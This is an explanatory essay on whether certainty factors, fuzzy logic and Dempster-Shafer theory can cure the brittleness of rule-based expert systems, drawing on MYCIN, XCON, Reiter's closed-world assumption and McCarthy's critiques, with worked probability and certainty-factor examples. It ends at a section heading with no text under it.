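# Whether certainty factors, fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory can rescue rule-based expert systems

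## How rule-based expert systems work

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialist field, using knowledge collected from human experts. Many expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored that knowledge as if-then rules, which together form the program's rule base. The standard example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford University developed from the early 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the choice of antibiotics. Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984) collects the research on MYCIN.

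One MYCIN rule, in English, reads: if the organism is gram-positive (a reaction to a laboratory stain), round and growing in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (.7) that it is a streptococcus. The rule includes a number because experts' inferences were seldom certain. An uncertainty calculus is a method for attaching such numbers to statements and combining them during inference. MYCIN's designers devised their own, called certainty factors. Other builders used fuzzy logic, which handles vague terms such as "warm", or Dempster-Shafer theory, which can commit belief to a group of possible answers without dividing it among them. Separately, critics complained that expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly, often without warning, on cases outside the scope their designers intended.

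### One mapping in three forms

Suppose a garage wants a program that diagnoses cars that will not start. Its builder describes each car by three attributes with two possible values each, and writes down a diagnosis for each of the eight possible combinations.

| Engine turns over | Headlights | Fuel tank | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | dim | empty | battery |
| no | dim | not empty | battery |
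| no | bright | empty | starter motor |
| no | bright | not empty | starter motor |
| yes | dim | empty | no fuel |
| yes | dim | not empty | ignition |
| yes | bright | empty | no fuel |
| yes | bright | not empty | ignition |

This is a decision table. A decision tree holds the same content as a series of questions. The mechanic first checks whether the engine turns over. If it does not, dim headlights point to the battery and bright ones to the starter motor. If it does, the mechanic looks at the fuel tank: an empty tank is the answer, and a tank with fuel in it points to the ignition. Each route through the tree is also an if-then rule:

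- If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the fault is the battery.
- If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are bright, then the fault is the starter motor.
- If the engine turns over and the tank is empty, then the fault is lack of fuel.
- If the engine turns over and the tank is not empty, then the fault is the ignition.

Four rules cover all eight rows because each rule leaves out an attribute that doesn't affect its answer. The three forms are otherwise interchangeable. Each maps a fixed list of attributes to a fixed list of answers, and all three give the same answer for each of the eight cars.

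Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, used the same kind of mapping but had a program, ID3, build the tree from examples. His illustration describes Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, which allows 36 different descriptions. From 14 mornings already sorted into suitable and unsuitable for some activity, ID3 produced a tree that also classifies mornings not among the examples. It classifies an overcast, cool, calm morning with normal humidity as suitable, because it tests outlook first and every overcast morning in the examples was suitable. Quinlan also noted that if two objects have the same value on every attribute but belong to different classes, no rule over those attributes can separate them. The garage's program, for example, gives the same diagnosis to two cars that turn over and have bright headlights and fuel in the tank, even if one has a dead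 ignition coil and the other a blocked fuel line.

Decision trees can be converted to rules mechanically, and the rules can then be improved. In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) used the training cases to generalise the rules he had extracted from a tree. The final rule set was usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on unseen cases. It no longer reproduced the tree exactly, though it still used the same attributes and classes.

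Converting rules back into a table proved a good way to find mistakes. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, described a checking program for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental treatment protocols. The checker gathers all the rules that set the same quantity, finds every attribute they mention, and makes a table with one row for each combination of values. In their example, the rules set the reduced dose of one drug and depended on three two-valued attributes, so the table again had eight rows. Two rules duplicated each other, two more gave conflicting doses for the same row, and two rows had no rule. During development, the checker brought up rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. However, the method assumes that somebody can list every situation. The checker can propose a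 rule for an empty row, but it can't detect that the rules have left out a relevant attribute.

### Matching and chaining

In a rule base of any size, the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, and the program has to decide which rules to try and in what order. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) divides such a program into the rules, a database that the rules both read and update, and a rule interpreter. The last two are more commonly called working memory and the inference engine. The rules stay the same from one consultation to the next, while working memory collects facts about the current case.

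MYCIN stored those facts as triples of an attribute, an object and a value, such as the gram stain of ORGANISM-1 being positive. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, in 1975 the program had 200 rules and 65 attributes, which he called clinical parameters. For most attributes, the program specified whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, or an item from a list, such as the list of all bacteria in the program. The attributes, their values and the kinds of object they describe make up the program's vocabulary. When a physician typed an answer outside this vocabulary, MYCIN looked for a synonym in its dictionary, then for a spelling mistake. If both failed, it displayed sample answers and repeated the question. Shortliffe remarked that a full set of values would completely describe a patient only if the attributes covered everything clinically relevant, which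 he called "a dubious assumption at present".

Pattern matching connects rules to facts. In the streptococcus rule, "the organism" is a blank. The engine fills it with ORGANISM-1 and compares the stored stain, shape and growth pattern with the three values in the rule. If all three match, the engine adds the conclusion to working memory. If any differs or is unknown, it skips the rule. Because the engine compares symbols, this step also shaped the wording of MYCIN's questions. A physician describing the diagnosis freely might write of a meningeal inflammation, probably infectious, and the program would have to work out that this meant meningitis. Shortliffe's team avoided the problem by having MYCIN ask whether there was evidence of meningitis, yes or no.

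An engine can search through the rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the data. Given the fact A and the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", the engine adds B and then C. Backward chaining starts from the goal. To prove C, the engine looks for a rule that concludes C and finds that it needs B, then looks for a rule that concludes B and finds that it needs A. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* page gives a short procedure for backward chaining. If the goal is already in working memory, it holds. Otherwise, the engine finds a rule that concludes the goal and tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If there is no such rule, it asks the user.

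MYCIN worked mainly backwards. Shortliffe gives the opening of a consultation, which goes as follows.

1. The engine begins with RULE092, the goal rule, which leads to a treatment recommendation if some organism requires therapy. Working memory holds nothing about this yet, so the engine looks for rules that could settle it.
2. RULE090 is one of them. By this rule, organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. There are no organisms on record, so the program asks the physician for any that the laboratory has found, and records ORGANISM-1. It now needs to know whether ORGANISM-1 is significant.
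3. Five rules bear on significance. One is RULE038, under which an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule in the program infers the site of a culture, so the program asks for it.
4. Suppose the physician names a site on MYCIN's list of sterile sites. RULE038 then succeeds, and the engine records that ORGANISM-1 is significant, with a number for the strength of the evidence. After trying the other four rules it returns to RULE090, concludes that the organism requires therapy, and so satisfies the first condition of RULE092.

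RULE092 has one more condition, which checks for organisms that the laboratory has not recovered. The program then compiles and ranks the possible drugs. Run forwards, the same chain would start with the site and end with the need for treatment. The designers preferred backward chaining because the physician could give one-word answers to relevant questions without guessing in advance which facts the program would use. It also reduced the number of questions. For example, RULE042, another rule about significance, also has a condition about the site, and if that condition fails, the engine drops the rule without asking about its other conditions.

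MYCIN tried every rule relevant to a question instead of stopping at the first one that succeeded. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, explains that hardly any single rule was conclusive, so the program had to accumulate evidence from several.

### The appeal of stored expertise

The main promoter of the approach was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whom Nils Nilsson introduces as the father of expert systems in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). In the mid-1960s he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had started DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. A lot of earlier work in artificial intelligence had looked for general problem-solving methods, but in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL and its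 successors that problem-solving power came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the inference method. Programs therefore had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He argued that people depend on specialist knowledge too, and that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist because expertise transfers poorly between specialties.

His newest evidence was PUFF, a program that interpreted lung function tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its builders kept MYCIN's inference engine but replaced the rules about infections with 55 rules that they had extracted from one lung specialist using 100 selected cases. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert readings about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the comparison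 treated severity. This is a strong result for so little work and supports the claim that knowledge matters more than method, although PUFF was tested only on the task for which the specialist had supplied the rules.

Rules had practical advantages too. MYCIN's builders found it useless to ask physicians for everything they knew, but physicians discussing a difficult patient would offer small pieces of knowledge that each fitted into a single rule. Physicians could read and criticise those rules. A builder could add a rule without reworking the others, and the program could explain its advice by printing the rules it had used. But rules were slow to collect. Quinlan put the usual rate at a few per person per day, when a complex task might need hundreds or thousands, and Feigenbaum called this a bottleneck. By 1986 some insiders thought the enthusiasm exceeded the results. Bobrow, Mittal and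 Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art" and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Feigenbaum described expert knowledge as largely "good guesses" and "good practice". Probability theory is the oldest way of reasoning with guesses, and Lucas and van der Gaag's *Introduction to Probability Theory* covers the parts that matter for expert systems.

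The prior probability of a hypothesis *h* is its probability before anyone has looked at the case, for example the share of a clinic's patients who have a certain disease. The conditional probability P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of *h* given the evidence *e*. Medical textbooks usually offer the reverse, P(*e* | *h*), since they describe the signs to expect in a patient who has the disease. Bayes' rule turns one into the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of *h* are P(*h*) divided by 1 − P(*h*), and the rule is

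odds of *h* after seeing *e* = λ × odds of *h* before, where λ = P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*).

The factor λ is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, so the prior probability is 10 per cent and the prior odds are 1 to 9. A certain symptom occurs in 80 per cent of patients with the disease and 10 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds for a patient with the symptom are therefore 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy have the symptom, and 80 out of 170 is 47 per cent. The patient then has a positive result on a laboratory test that is positive for 60 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy. This result has a likelihood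 ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 24 to 9 and the probability to 73 per cent.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the symptom and the test are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has the disease, learning one gives no further information about the other. Heckerman (2013) states in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* that this must hold both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Ignoring this condition can cause a large error. If the second finding were only the first symptom recorded under another name, the correct probability would stay at 47 per cent, but multiplying by 8 again would raise it to 88 per cent.

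People assumed conditional independence because diagnosis without it requires far too many numbers. With 10 diseases and 20 yes-or-no findings, a program that makes the assumption needs 200 conditional probabilities and 9 priors. Without it, each disease needs more than a million conditional probabilities. The diagnostic programs of the 1960s also assumed that every patient had exactly one of the listed diseases. Lucas and van der Gaag note that real cases generally broke these assumptions, but that the programs still performed quite well on small, clear-cut problems. They add that interest faded in the early 1970s partly because larger problems required too much data. In *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (1976), Duda, Hart and Nilsson kept the Bayesian approach for rule-based programs and relied on experts' judgement where statistical samples were missing.

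Rules needed numbers because the experts who supplied the rules were often guessing. In the worked example, the disease, the symptom and the test were all listed before the first patient arrived, and the arithmetic only shifted belief among them. The example therefore doesn't show whether the numbers also help when the rules leave out the fact that matters or the correct answer.

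## What an open world asks of a program

Three cars arrive at a garage, and the diagnosis program has trouble with each. The first has a broken fuel gauge. The tank is either empty or not, and the program has a term for this, but nobody has looked. This is doubt about the truth of a statement the program can already express, and a probability suits it. If 70 per cent of cars in this condition have run out of fuel, the mechanic can enter that figure and the program can weigh "no fuel" against "ignition" as diagnoses.

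Another car's headlights glow weakly. The mechanic could measure their brightness exactly and still hesitate between "dim" and "bright", because there is no exact boundary between the two. The program has the right term and the mechanic has all the facts, but the term is vague.

The remaining car has a blocked fuel line, which the program misdiagnoses as an ignition fault. The mechanic was sure of every observation, and none was a borderline case. The program went wrong because its vocabulary has no term for fuel lines. Open-world knowledge is the knowledge a program needs for cases like this one, where nobody listed all the relevant facts or kinds of thing in advance.

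Real cases often mix these troubles. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, called the mixture the common sense informatic situation. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy 2006) describes it as one in which people know only part of what they could observe, know only part of the theory that applies, and have to use ill-defined concepts. These correspond roughly to the broken gauge, the blocked line and the headlights. McCarthy thought ill-defined concepts could still be useful, because the setting often makes them precise enough. A child can pick out the lemons in a shop without a definition of a lemon, since the shop stocks nothing halfway between a lemon and an orange. A missing term is harder to work around, because the setting can't give a program that only has a term for the tank a way to ask about the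 fuel line.

### The logician's closed world

Logicians use "open world" in a narrower sense. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) compares two ways for a program to answer questions from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Under the open-world assumption, the program concludes only what follows from the database, so a missing entry leaves the question undecided.

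Reiter's example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, a program using the open-world assumption can name nobody, because no entry rules anyone out. Under the closed-world assumption it answers c and d, as most people would expect. To answer such questions without the closed-world assumption, somebody would have to enter all eight negative facts beside the four positive ones, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

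Reiter wrote that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and that a school unsure whether teacher a teaches C could not use it. He thought that most applications met the condition. The assumption can also produce contradictions. If a database records only that the fault is either the battery or the starter motor, the program can prove neither, so it denies both and contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this never happens in a database of plain if-then rules, each with a single positive conclusion and no negated conditions. Its answers can still be wrong, though, if somebody forgot to enter a flight.

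Both of Reiter's worlds contain the same four teachers. Opening the world in his sense leaves it undecided whether c teaches B, which is the same kind of doubt as the broken fuel gauge, but it doesn't allow for a fifth teacher. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) calls this restriction the domain closure assumption, which says that only the individuals in the database exist. An open world in the practical sense doesn't have this restriction, and a program working in it can also lack the terms for whole relations. A school's database might have no way to record that one teacher is covering for another, and then even a full list of teachers would not help the program work out who is in the classroom.

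### Where MYCIN's vocabulary ended

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted him and applied the word to large software in general when it meets problems its builders did not foresee.

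McCarthy took MYCIN as his example and began with its ontology, the things its variables can stand for. The ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were not properly part of it. MYCIN asked many questions about the current patient, but no variable ranged over patients, so it never compared two of them. McCarthy thought this would make it difficult to modify the program to learn from its experience. Bobrow and colleagues add that MYCIN had no physiological model of health or disease, and no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure diseases.

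These gaps limited the questions the program could answer. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of McCarthy's lecture, points out that MYCIN could not estimate when a patient would be ready to go home, or answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but the rules recorded only which treatment to recommend for a given set of findings.

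Sometimes the gap left the physician without help but was at least obvious. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the *Legionella* bacteria that cause it only after MYCIN was finished. McCarthy described the program as very stubborn about new bacteria, because it simply replied "unrecognized response".

McCarthy's cholera example is more worrying. If a physician told MYCIN that the patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the treatment ended. *Common Sense Knowledge* explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the drug is working, and this fluid loss is likely to kill the patient. McCarthy said that every system he knew of represented an event by the new situation that results from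 it, which cannot represent two processes running at once.

Nothing in the cholera case is uncertain. The physician has identified the organism, MYCIN has a name for it, and the drug works against it. The probability of cholera was already as high as it could be, so a better estimate would not have changed the advice.

McCarthy reported that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists asked to perform in the same way. When he asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others thought it far from usable because it had no way of detecting its own limits. McCarthy suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

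### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

One response to the cholera case is to add a condition to the rule, but there is always another condition to add. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with an old puzzle about crossing a river by boat. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program would need a rule that if people get into a boat on one shore, something propels it to the other shore, and they get out, then they are on the other shore. But a rowing boat may have a leak or no oars, and if we add those exceptions, a critic can always think of another. We want to state that the boat will work unless something prevents it, but nobody can list in advance everything that might.

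His remedy was circumscription, a formal way of conjecturing that the only exceptions are the ones the known facts require. The program may withdraw the conjecture when it receives new facts. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the end of the 1984 lecture, applies the idea to birds. A database can state that birds fly and that penguins don't, and people can later add further exceptions, or exceptions to those, without rewriting the earlier statements. An incomplete list is then much less of a problem, although somebody still has to state each new exception in terms the program can use.

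In conversation, people expect to be told about exceptions, and McCarthy illustrated this convention with a dispute over a bird cage. If a customer orders a cage and the builder leaves off the top, a judge will side with the customer, because the bird might fly away. If the builder puts a top on and the customer refuses to pay full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird couldn't fly. Physicians presumably follow the same convention and would expect a colleague to tell them at once that a patient was severely dehydrated. A physician answering MYCIN's questions in one word had no way to mention it.

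### XCON and a changing catalogue

Diagnosis involves so much guesswork that it is hard to separate MYCIN's problems with uncertainty from its problems with vocabulary. XCON is a clearer case. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University first built it, under the name R1, for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It checked customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, notes that builders often need uncertain reasoning for diagnosis but rarely for configuration. One XCON rule he paraphrases has no certainty factor and doesn't need one. When a cabinet has space for a power supply and none is available, the program finds one of the right voltage and frequency and adds it to the order.

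McDermott (1980), in *R1*, reported 480 rules and 420 components, with about eight relevant properties for each component, and concluded that refining and extending the knowledge in such a program "is quite easy". But according to Polit (1984), in *R1 And Beyond*, the version DEC received in 1980 had about 750 rules, and the total reached about 1,000 after a year or so and then 2,500. Bobrow and colleagues put it at about 3,500 in 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. By Neumann's account, its parts database had reached about 20,000 entries.

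Bobrow and colleagues break down the 2,500 or so rules that DEC and Carnegie Mellon had added to XCON by 1986. Somewhat less than 40 per cent made major refinements to knowledge the program already had, and another 10 per cent made minor ones. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 per cent extended the task itself, for example to laying out cables. So about half of the new rules were needed because the program had to cover more than its first builders had planned for. The group that maintained XCON sorted the problems users reported into wrong component descriptions, wrong configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, input errors, and confusion on the user's part. Attaching a measure of uncertainty to each rule seems unlikely to have fixed any of these.

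Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed each year, and found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment came close to that rate. Their engineers were troubled most by having no control over when the changes came. A configuration program that could not handle a new feature lost much of its value as soon as the feature went on sale.

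Some of XCON's upkeep had nothing to do with the outside world. Neumann describes rule developers who struggled to make the rules run in the right order because their predecessors had used various tricks to force it. Some rules covered more than one situation, so nobody could be sure what they had been for. DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, to deal with these problems, but the rules would still have needed updating when DEC released new computers.

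XCON had an advantage over a program that diagnoses infections, because DEC chose its own products. Somebody at the company knew about each new part and could look up its properties, whereas nobody has a list of the bacteria that will appear next year. XCON still needed costly maintenance, but it configured more than 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, and Bobrow and colleagues thought the maintenance was well worth the cost. A company can keep a rule base up to date in a changing domain if it employs enough people to do it.

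### The argument from vocabulary

These cases support a general argument against relying on an uncertainty calculus to cure brittleness.

1. Every uncertainty calculus assigns numbers to statements built from the program's vocabulary.
2. In an open-world failure, the advice goes wrong because of something that no statement in that vocabulary describes.
3. So no assignment of numbers represents what went wrong.

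The builder of an expert system needs a statement, such as "the tank is empty", "the headlights are dim" or "the fault is the battery or the starter motor", before attaching a number to it. This is true whether the number is a probability, a certainty factor, a degree of truth or a share of belief.

Quinlan's point that no rule can separate objects with identical attributes also holds for scores. If *d*(*x*) is the program's description of a case *x*, including any numbers the user supplies, then everything the program outputs, scores included, is some function *f* of *d*(*x*). If two cases *x* and *y* have the same description, as the cars with the blocked fuel line and the dead ignition coil do, then *f*(*d*(*x*)) = *f*(*d*(*y*)) whatever *f* is. Replacing certainty factors with probabilities or any other score changes only *f*, so the builder has to change the description *d* to separate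 the two cars.

The argument has two limits. First, a number can be right on average without representing the cause. If 80 of every 100 cars with this description have an ignition fault, then 80 per cent is the correct probability, even though the program cannot express what is wrong with the other 20. Second, some brittle behaviour falls outside the second premise. When the checking program for ONCOCIN found combinations of listed values that no rule covered, the vocabulary was adequate for those combinations and only a rule was missing.

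There are three obvious replies. The builder can add "other" to the list of answers or write more rules, both of which change what the program can express. The third reply is that, although a score can't represent the fuel line, a low score can still warn the user that something is wrong, with no change to the vocabulary.

### Can a low score serve as a warning?

For this to work, the score has to fall when something unlisted matters. An invented example shows when it does. A clinic's program lists two equally common diseases, A and B, and assumes that every patient has exactly one. Of patients with A, 80 per cent have a cough and 10 per cent have a rash. For B the figures are reversed. Given the disease, the two signs are independent.

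| Signs | Share of A patients | Share of B patients | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cough only | 72% | 2% | 97% |
| rash only | 2% | 72% | 3% |
| both | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| neither | 18% | 18% | 50% |

A patient may have a disease that is not on the list. If it causes both a cough and a rash, the program splits its belief evenly between A and B, and an alert physician may suspect that neither is right. If it causes only a cough, the program reports A with a probability of 97 per cent. An unlisted disease lowers the score only when its signs conflict with the patterns the program already has.

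The warning also appears when the patient has a listed disease. Among patients who have A or B, 26 per cent have both signs or neither, and they also get 50 per cent. A physician who sees that figure can't tell an unlisted disease from an atypical case of a listed one.

A more careful designer might ignore the split between A and B and have the program check how unusual a patient's signs are among all patients with either disease. Only 8 per cent have both signs, so the program could flag those patients as a poor fit. This is a better alarm than a close split between A and B, because it responds to poor fit. But 37 per cent of the clinic's ordinary patients have a cough alone, so the program would still not flag a patient whose unlisted disease causes only a cough.

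McCarthy's two medical cases also count against the reply. In the *Legionella* case, MYCIN warned the user because it could not match the typed name against its list, not because of the score. The warning also depended on the physician already knowing which organism to name. In the cholera case, the listed facts agreed with one another and pointed firmly to an antibiotic that would work, so nothing lowered the score.

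The physician protects the cholera patient. McCarthy conceded that MYCIN "does reasonably well without common sense", provided that its user has common sense and understands the program's limitations. He expected a physician who read the tetracycline advice to know that the diarrhoea needed treating too, and to look elsewhere for how to do it. After the lecture, a questioner proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it as well.

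With such a user, a low score is useful because it takes no extra work to produce and, when the score does fall, it prompts someone competent to look again. But the physician has to recognize the limits of the program's competence without its help, since, as Bobrow and colleagues observe, the knowledge in such systems often comes with no statement of its limits. A physician who didn't know that cholera kills by dehydration would have seen a confident recommendation and had no reason to doubt it.

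## Certainty factors in MYCIN

Nobody doubted the facts in the cholera case, but most of MYCIN's inferences were less certain, and its builders noticed this as soon as they began writing rules. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, the physicians who supplied the rules kept using words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". DENDRAL's rules had needed no such words because they treated each event in the laboratory instrument as either happening or not, and its builders nested the rules so that contradictory evidence never arose. MYCIN's builders never found a similar arrangement for infections, so when findings in one consultation pointed to different organisms, the program had to weigh them.

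The builders therefore attached numbers to their rules and to each fact in working memory. A fact's number represented the degree of belief in it. An organism could have several possible identities at once, each with its own number.

### The turn away from Bayes' rule

The team first planned to treat these numbers as probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule, as most medical diagnosis programs did. Shortliffe, who was writing his doctoral thesis on MYCIN, then spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science. He and Buchanan settled on a different scheme and published it in 1975.

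Part of their reason was that Bayes' rule needed either more data than anyone had or assumptions, such as conditional independence, that generally did not hold in real cases. Shortliffe and Buchanan thought that the method "becomes unworkable" in a realistic system. Wyatt (1999) disputes this in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, citing a simple Bayesian program from Leeds that used 55 findings to diagnose abdominal pain. The program halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals.

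MYCIN's designers doubted that experts' numbers were probabilities. One rule assigned 0.7 to the conclusion that an organism was streptococcus, based on its stain, shape and growth pattern. If the 0.7 were a probability, an expert who accepted it would have to accept a probability of 0.3 that the organism was something else. Experts did not necessarily accept the 0.3, because they saw no reason why findings they had offered as evidence for streptococcus should also count against it. An expert who reacts like this is probably describing how much the findings change her opinion, rather than how sure she is after considering them.

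### Belief, disbelief and their difference

The 1975 definitions measure a change of this kind. Shortliffe and Buchanan gave each hypothesis *h* and piece of evidence *e* a measure of belief, MB, and a measure of disbelief, MD. If *e* raises the probability of *h*, then

MB = (P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)), and MD = 0.

If *e* lowers it, then

MD = (P(*h*) − P(*h* | *e*)) / P(*h*), and MB = 0.

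The certainty factor (CF) is MB − MD. A positive CF is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. In the first section's invented clinic, a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 10 to 47 per cent, removing 37 of the 90 points of doubt, so its CF is 0.41. A finding that halved the probability from 10 to 5 per cent would have a CF of −0.5. A CF of 1 means that the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 that it rules the hypothesis out, and 0 that it has no bearing. Evidence with a CF of 0.7 for streptococcus has a CF of −0.7 for "not streptococcus", rather than 0.3, which resolves the earlier puzzle.

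Physicians did not have to do this arithmetic. They judged whether a finding supported or counted against a conclusion and rated its strength on a scale up to 10, which the team divided by 10. The program never used prior probabilities. The builders justified this by noting that when many organisms are possible, each has a small prior, so the CF is close to the plain probability P(*h* | *e*). That is reasonable for the identity of an organism. But MYCIN used the same scheme for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. A CF of 0.5 raises the probability of a hypothesis to about 50 per cent if its prior is 1 per cent, but to 75 per cent if its prior is 50 per cent.

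In practice, certainty factors (CFs) also included judgements that their definition left out. The rule that suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* bacteria omits several other organisms that infect burns. Its author gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A low CF could also mean that the author doubted the rule. A single CF might therefore combine the strength of the evidence, the danger of missing the disease and the author's confidence in the rule, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

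### Combining the numbers

MYCIN had a function for each way in which rules and conditions can meet.

| Situation | Resulting CF |
| --- | --- |
| Conditions joined by AND | the lowest CF among the conditions |
| Conditions joined by OR | the highest CF among the conditions |
| A rule whose conditions are themselves uncertain (a chain) | the rule's CF × the CF of its conditions |
| Two rules supporting a conclusion with CFs *X* and *Y* | *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*) |
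| Rules on both sides | MB − MD (in the 1975 version) |

Under the fourth function, the second rule reduces the doubt remaining after the first in proportion to its own strength. Rules against a conclusion build up disbelief in the same way.

Suppose a physician is certain of an organism's stain (1.0), fairly sure that it is round (0.9) and less sure that it grows in chains (0.6).

1. The streptococcus rule joins the three conditions by AND, so together they have a CF of 0.6.
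2. The rule's own CF is 0.7, so it supports streptococcus with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
3. Another rule supports streptococcus with 0.4. The total belief is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.65.
4. A third rule opposes it with 0.3. The CF for streptococcus is 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35.
5. A further rule draws some conclusion from the presence of streptococcus, with a CF of 0.5. That conclusion gets 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.18.

MYCIN's builders usually split a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. The two forms are equivalent when the rules are certain, but if every rule has a CF of 0.5 and all three conditions are true, the single rule gives D a CF of 0.5 and the three separate rules give it 0.875. Carli Scott, a member of the team, pointed out a way to write the single rule in a form MYCIN accepted, and the builders noted that its results would differ from those of the separate rules. They left the discrepancy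 alone because they didn't think it would matter much in practice.

### The threshold, the contrary rule and the drift towards 1

The 0.18 in the last step would have had no further effect, because MYCIN generally treated a condition as unknown unless its CF exceeded 0.2. The builders added this threshold to keep the program from tracing very weak evidence back through a chain of rules, and questioning the physician along the way, to reach a conclusion with little support.

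Together with the subtraction of disbelief from belief, the threshold led to some wrong inferences. If eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 all support a hypothesis, the total belief is about 0.999. One contrary rule with a CF of 0.8 then reduces the result to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. This is just under the threshold, so a single rule could cancel any number of rules on the other side. Bill van Melle, another member of the group, changed the definition to

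CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − the smaller of MB and MD).

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995. When belief and disbelief are close, the result stays low. For example, belief of 0.55 against disbelief of 0.5 gives 0.1. In the streptococcus example, the CF after the contrary rule rises from 0.35 to 0.5, and the final conclusion rises from 0.18 to 0.25 and passes the threshold. The program also no longer had to store belief and disbelief separately. From about 1977 the change applied to every program built with EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN's engine without its medical rules.

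Another complaint was that weak rules added up too quickly. Ten rules with a CF of 0.3 give a combined CF of 0.97, and 22 rules with a CF of only 0.1 give 0.90. MYCIN's builders considered damping the combining function but never did, because the problem didn't become serious in infectious diseases.

In February 1976 the MYCIN team argued over rules too weak to cross the 0.2 threshold on their own. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, had given some signs CFs of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 so that several together would cross it, which takes five rules at 0.05 or three at 0.1. William Clancey objected that nobody had a feel for the difference between 0.05 and 0.1, and that evidence below 0.2 was by definition something the program did not know. Jan Aikins worried that a doctor in Boston could no longer add a rule without upsetting Yu's system, and that specialists elsewhere would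 disagree with the numbers. Yu welcomed disagreement, answering that the program dealt with human lives and that the team had better know if a physician on the East Coast had data against his CFs.

### Adams on what the model assumes

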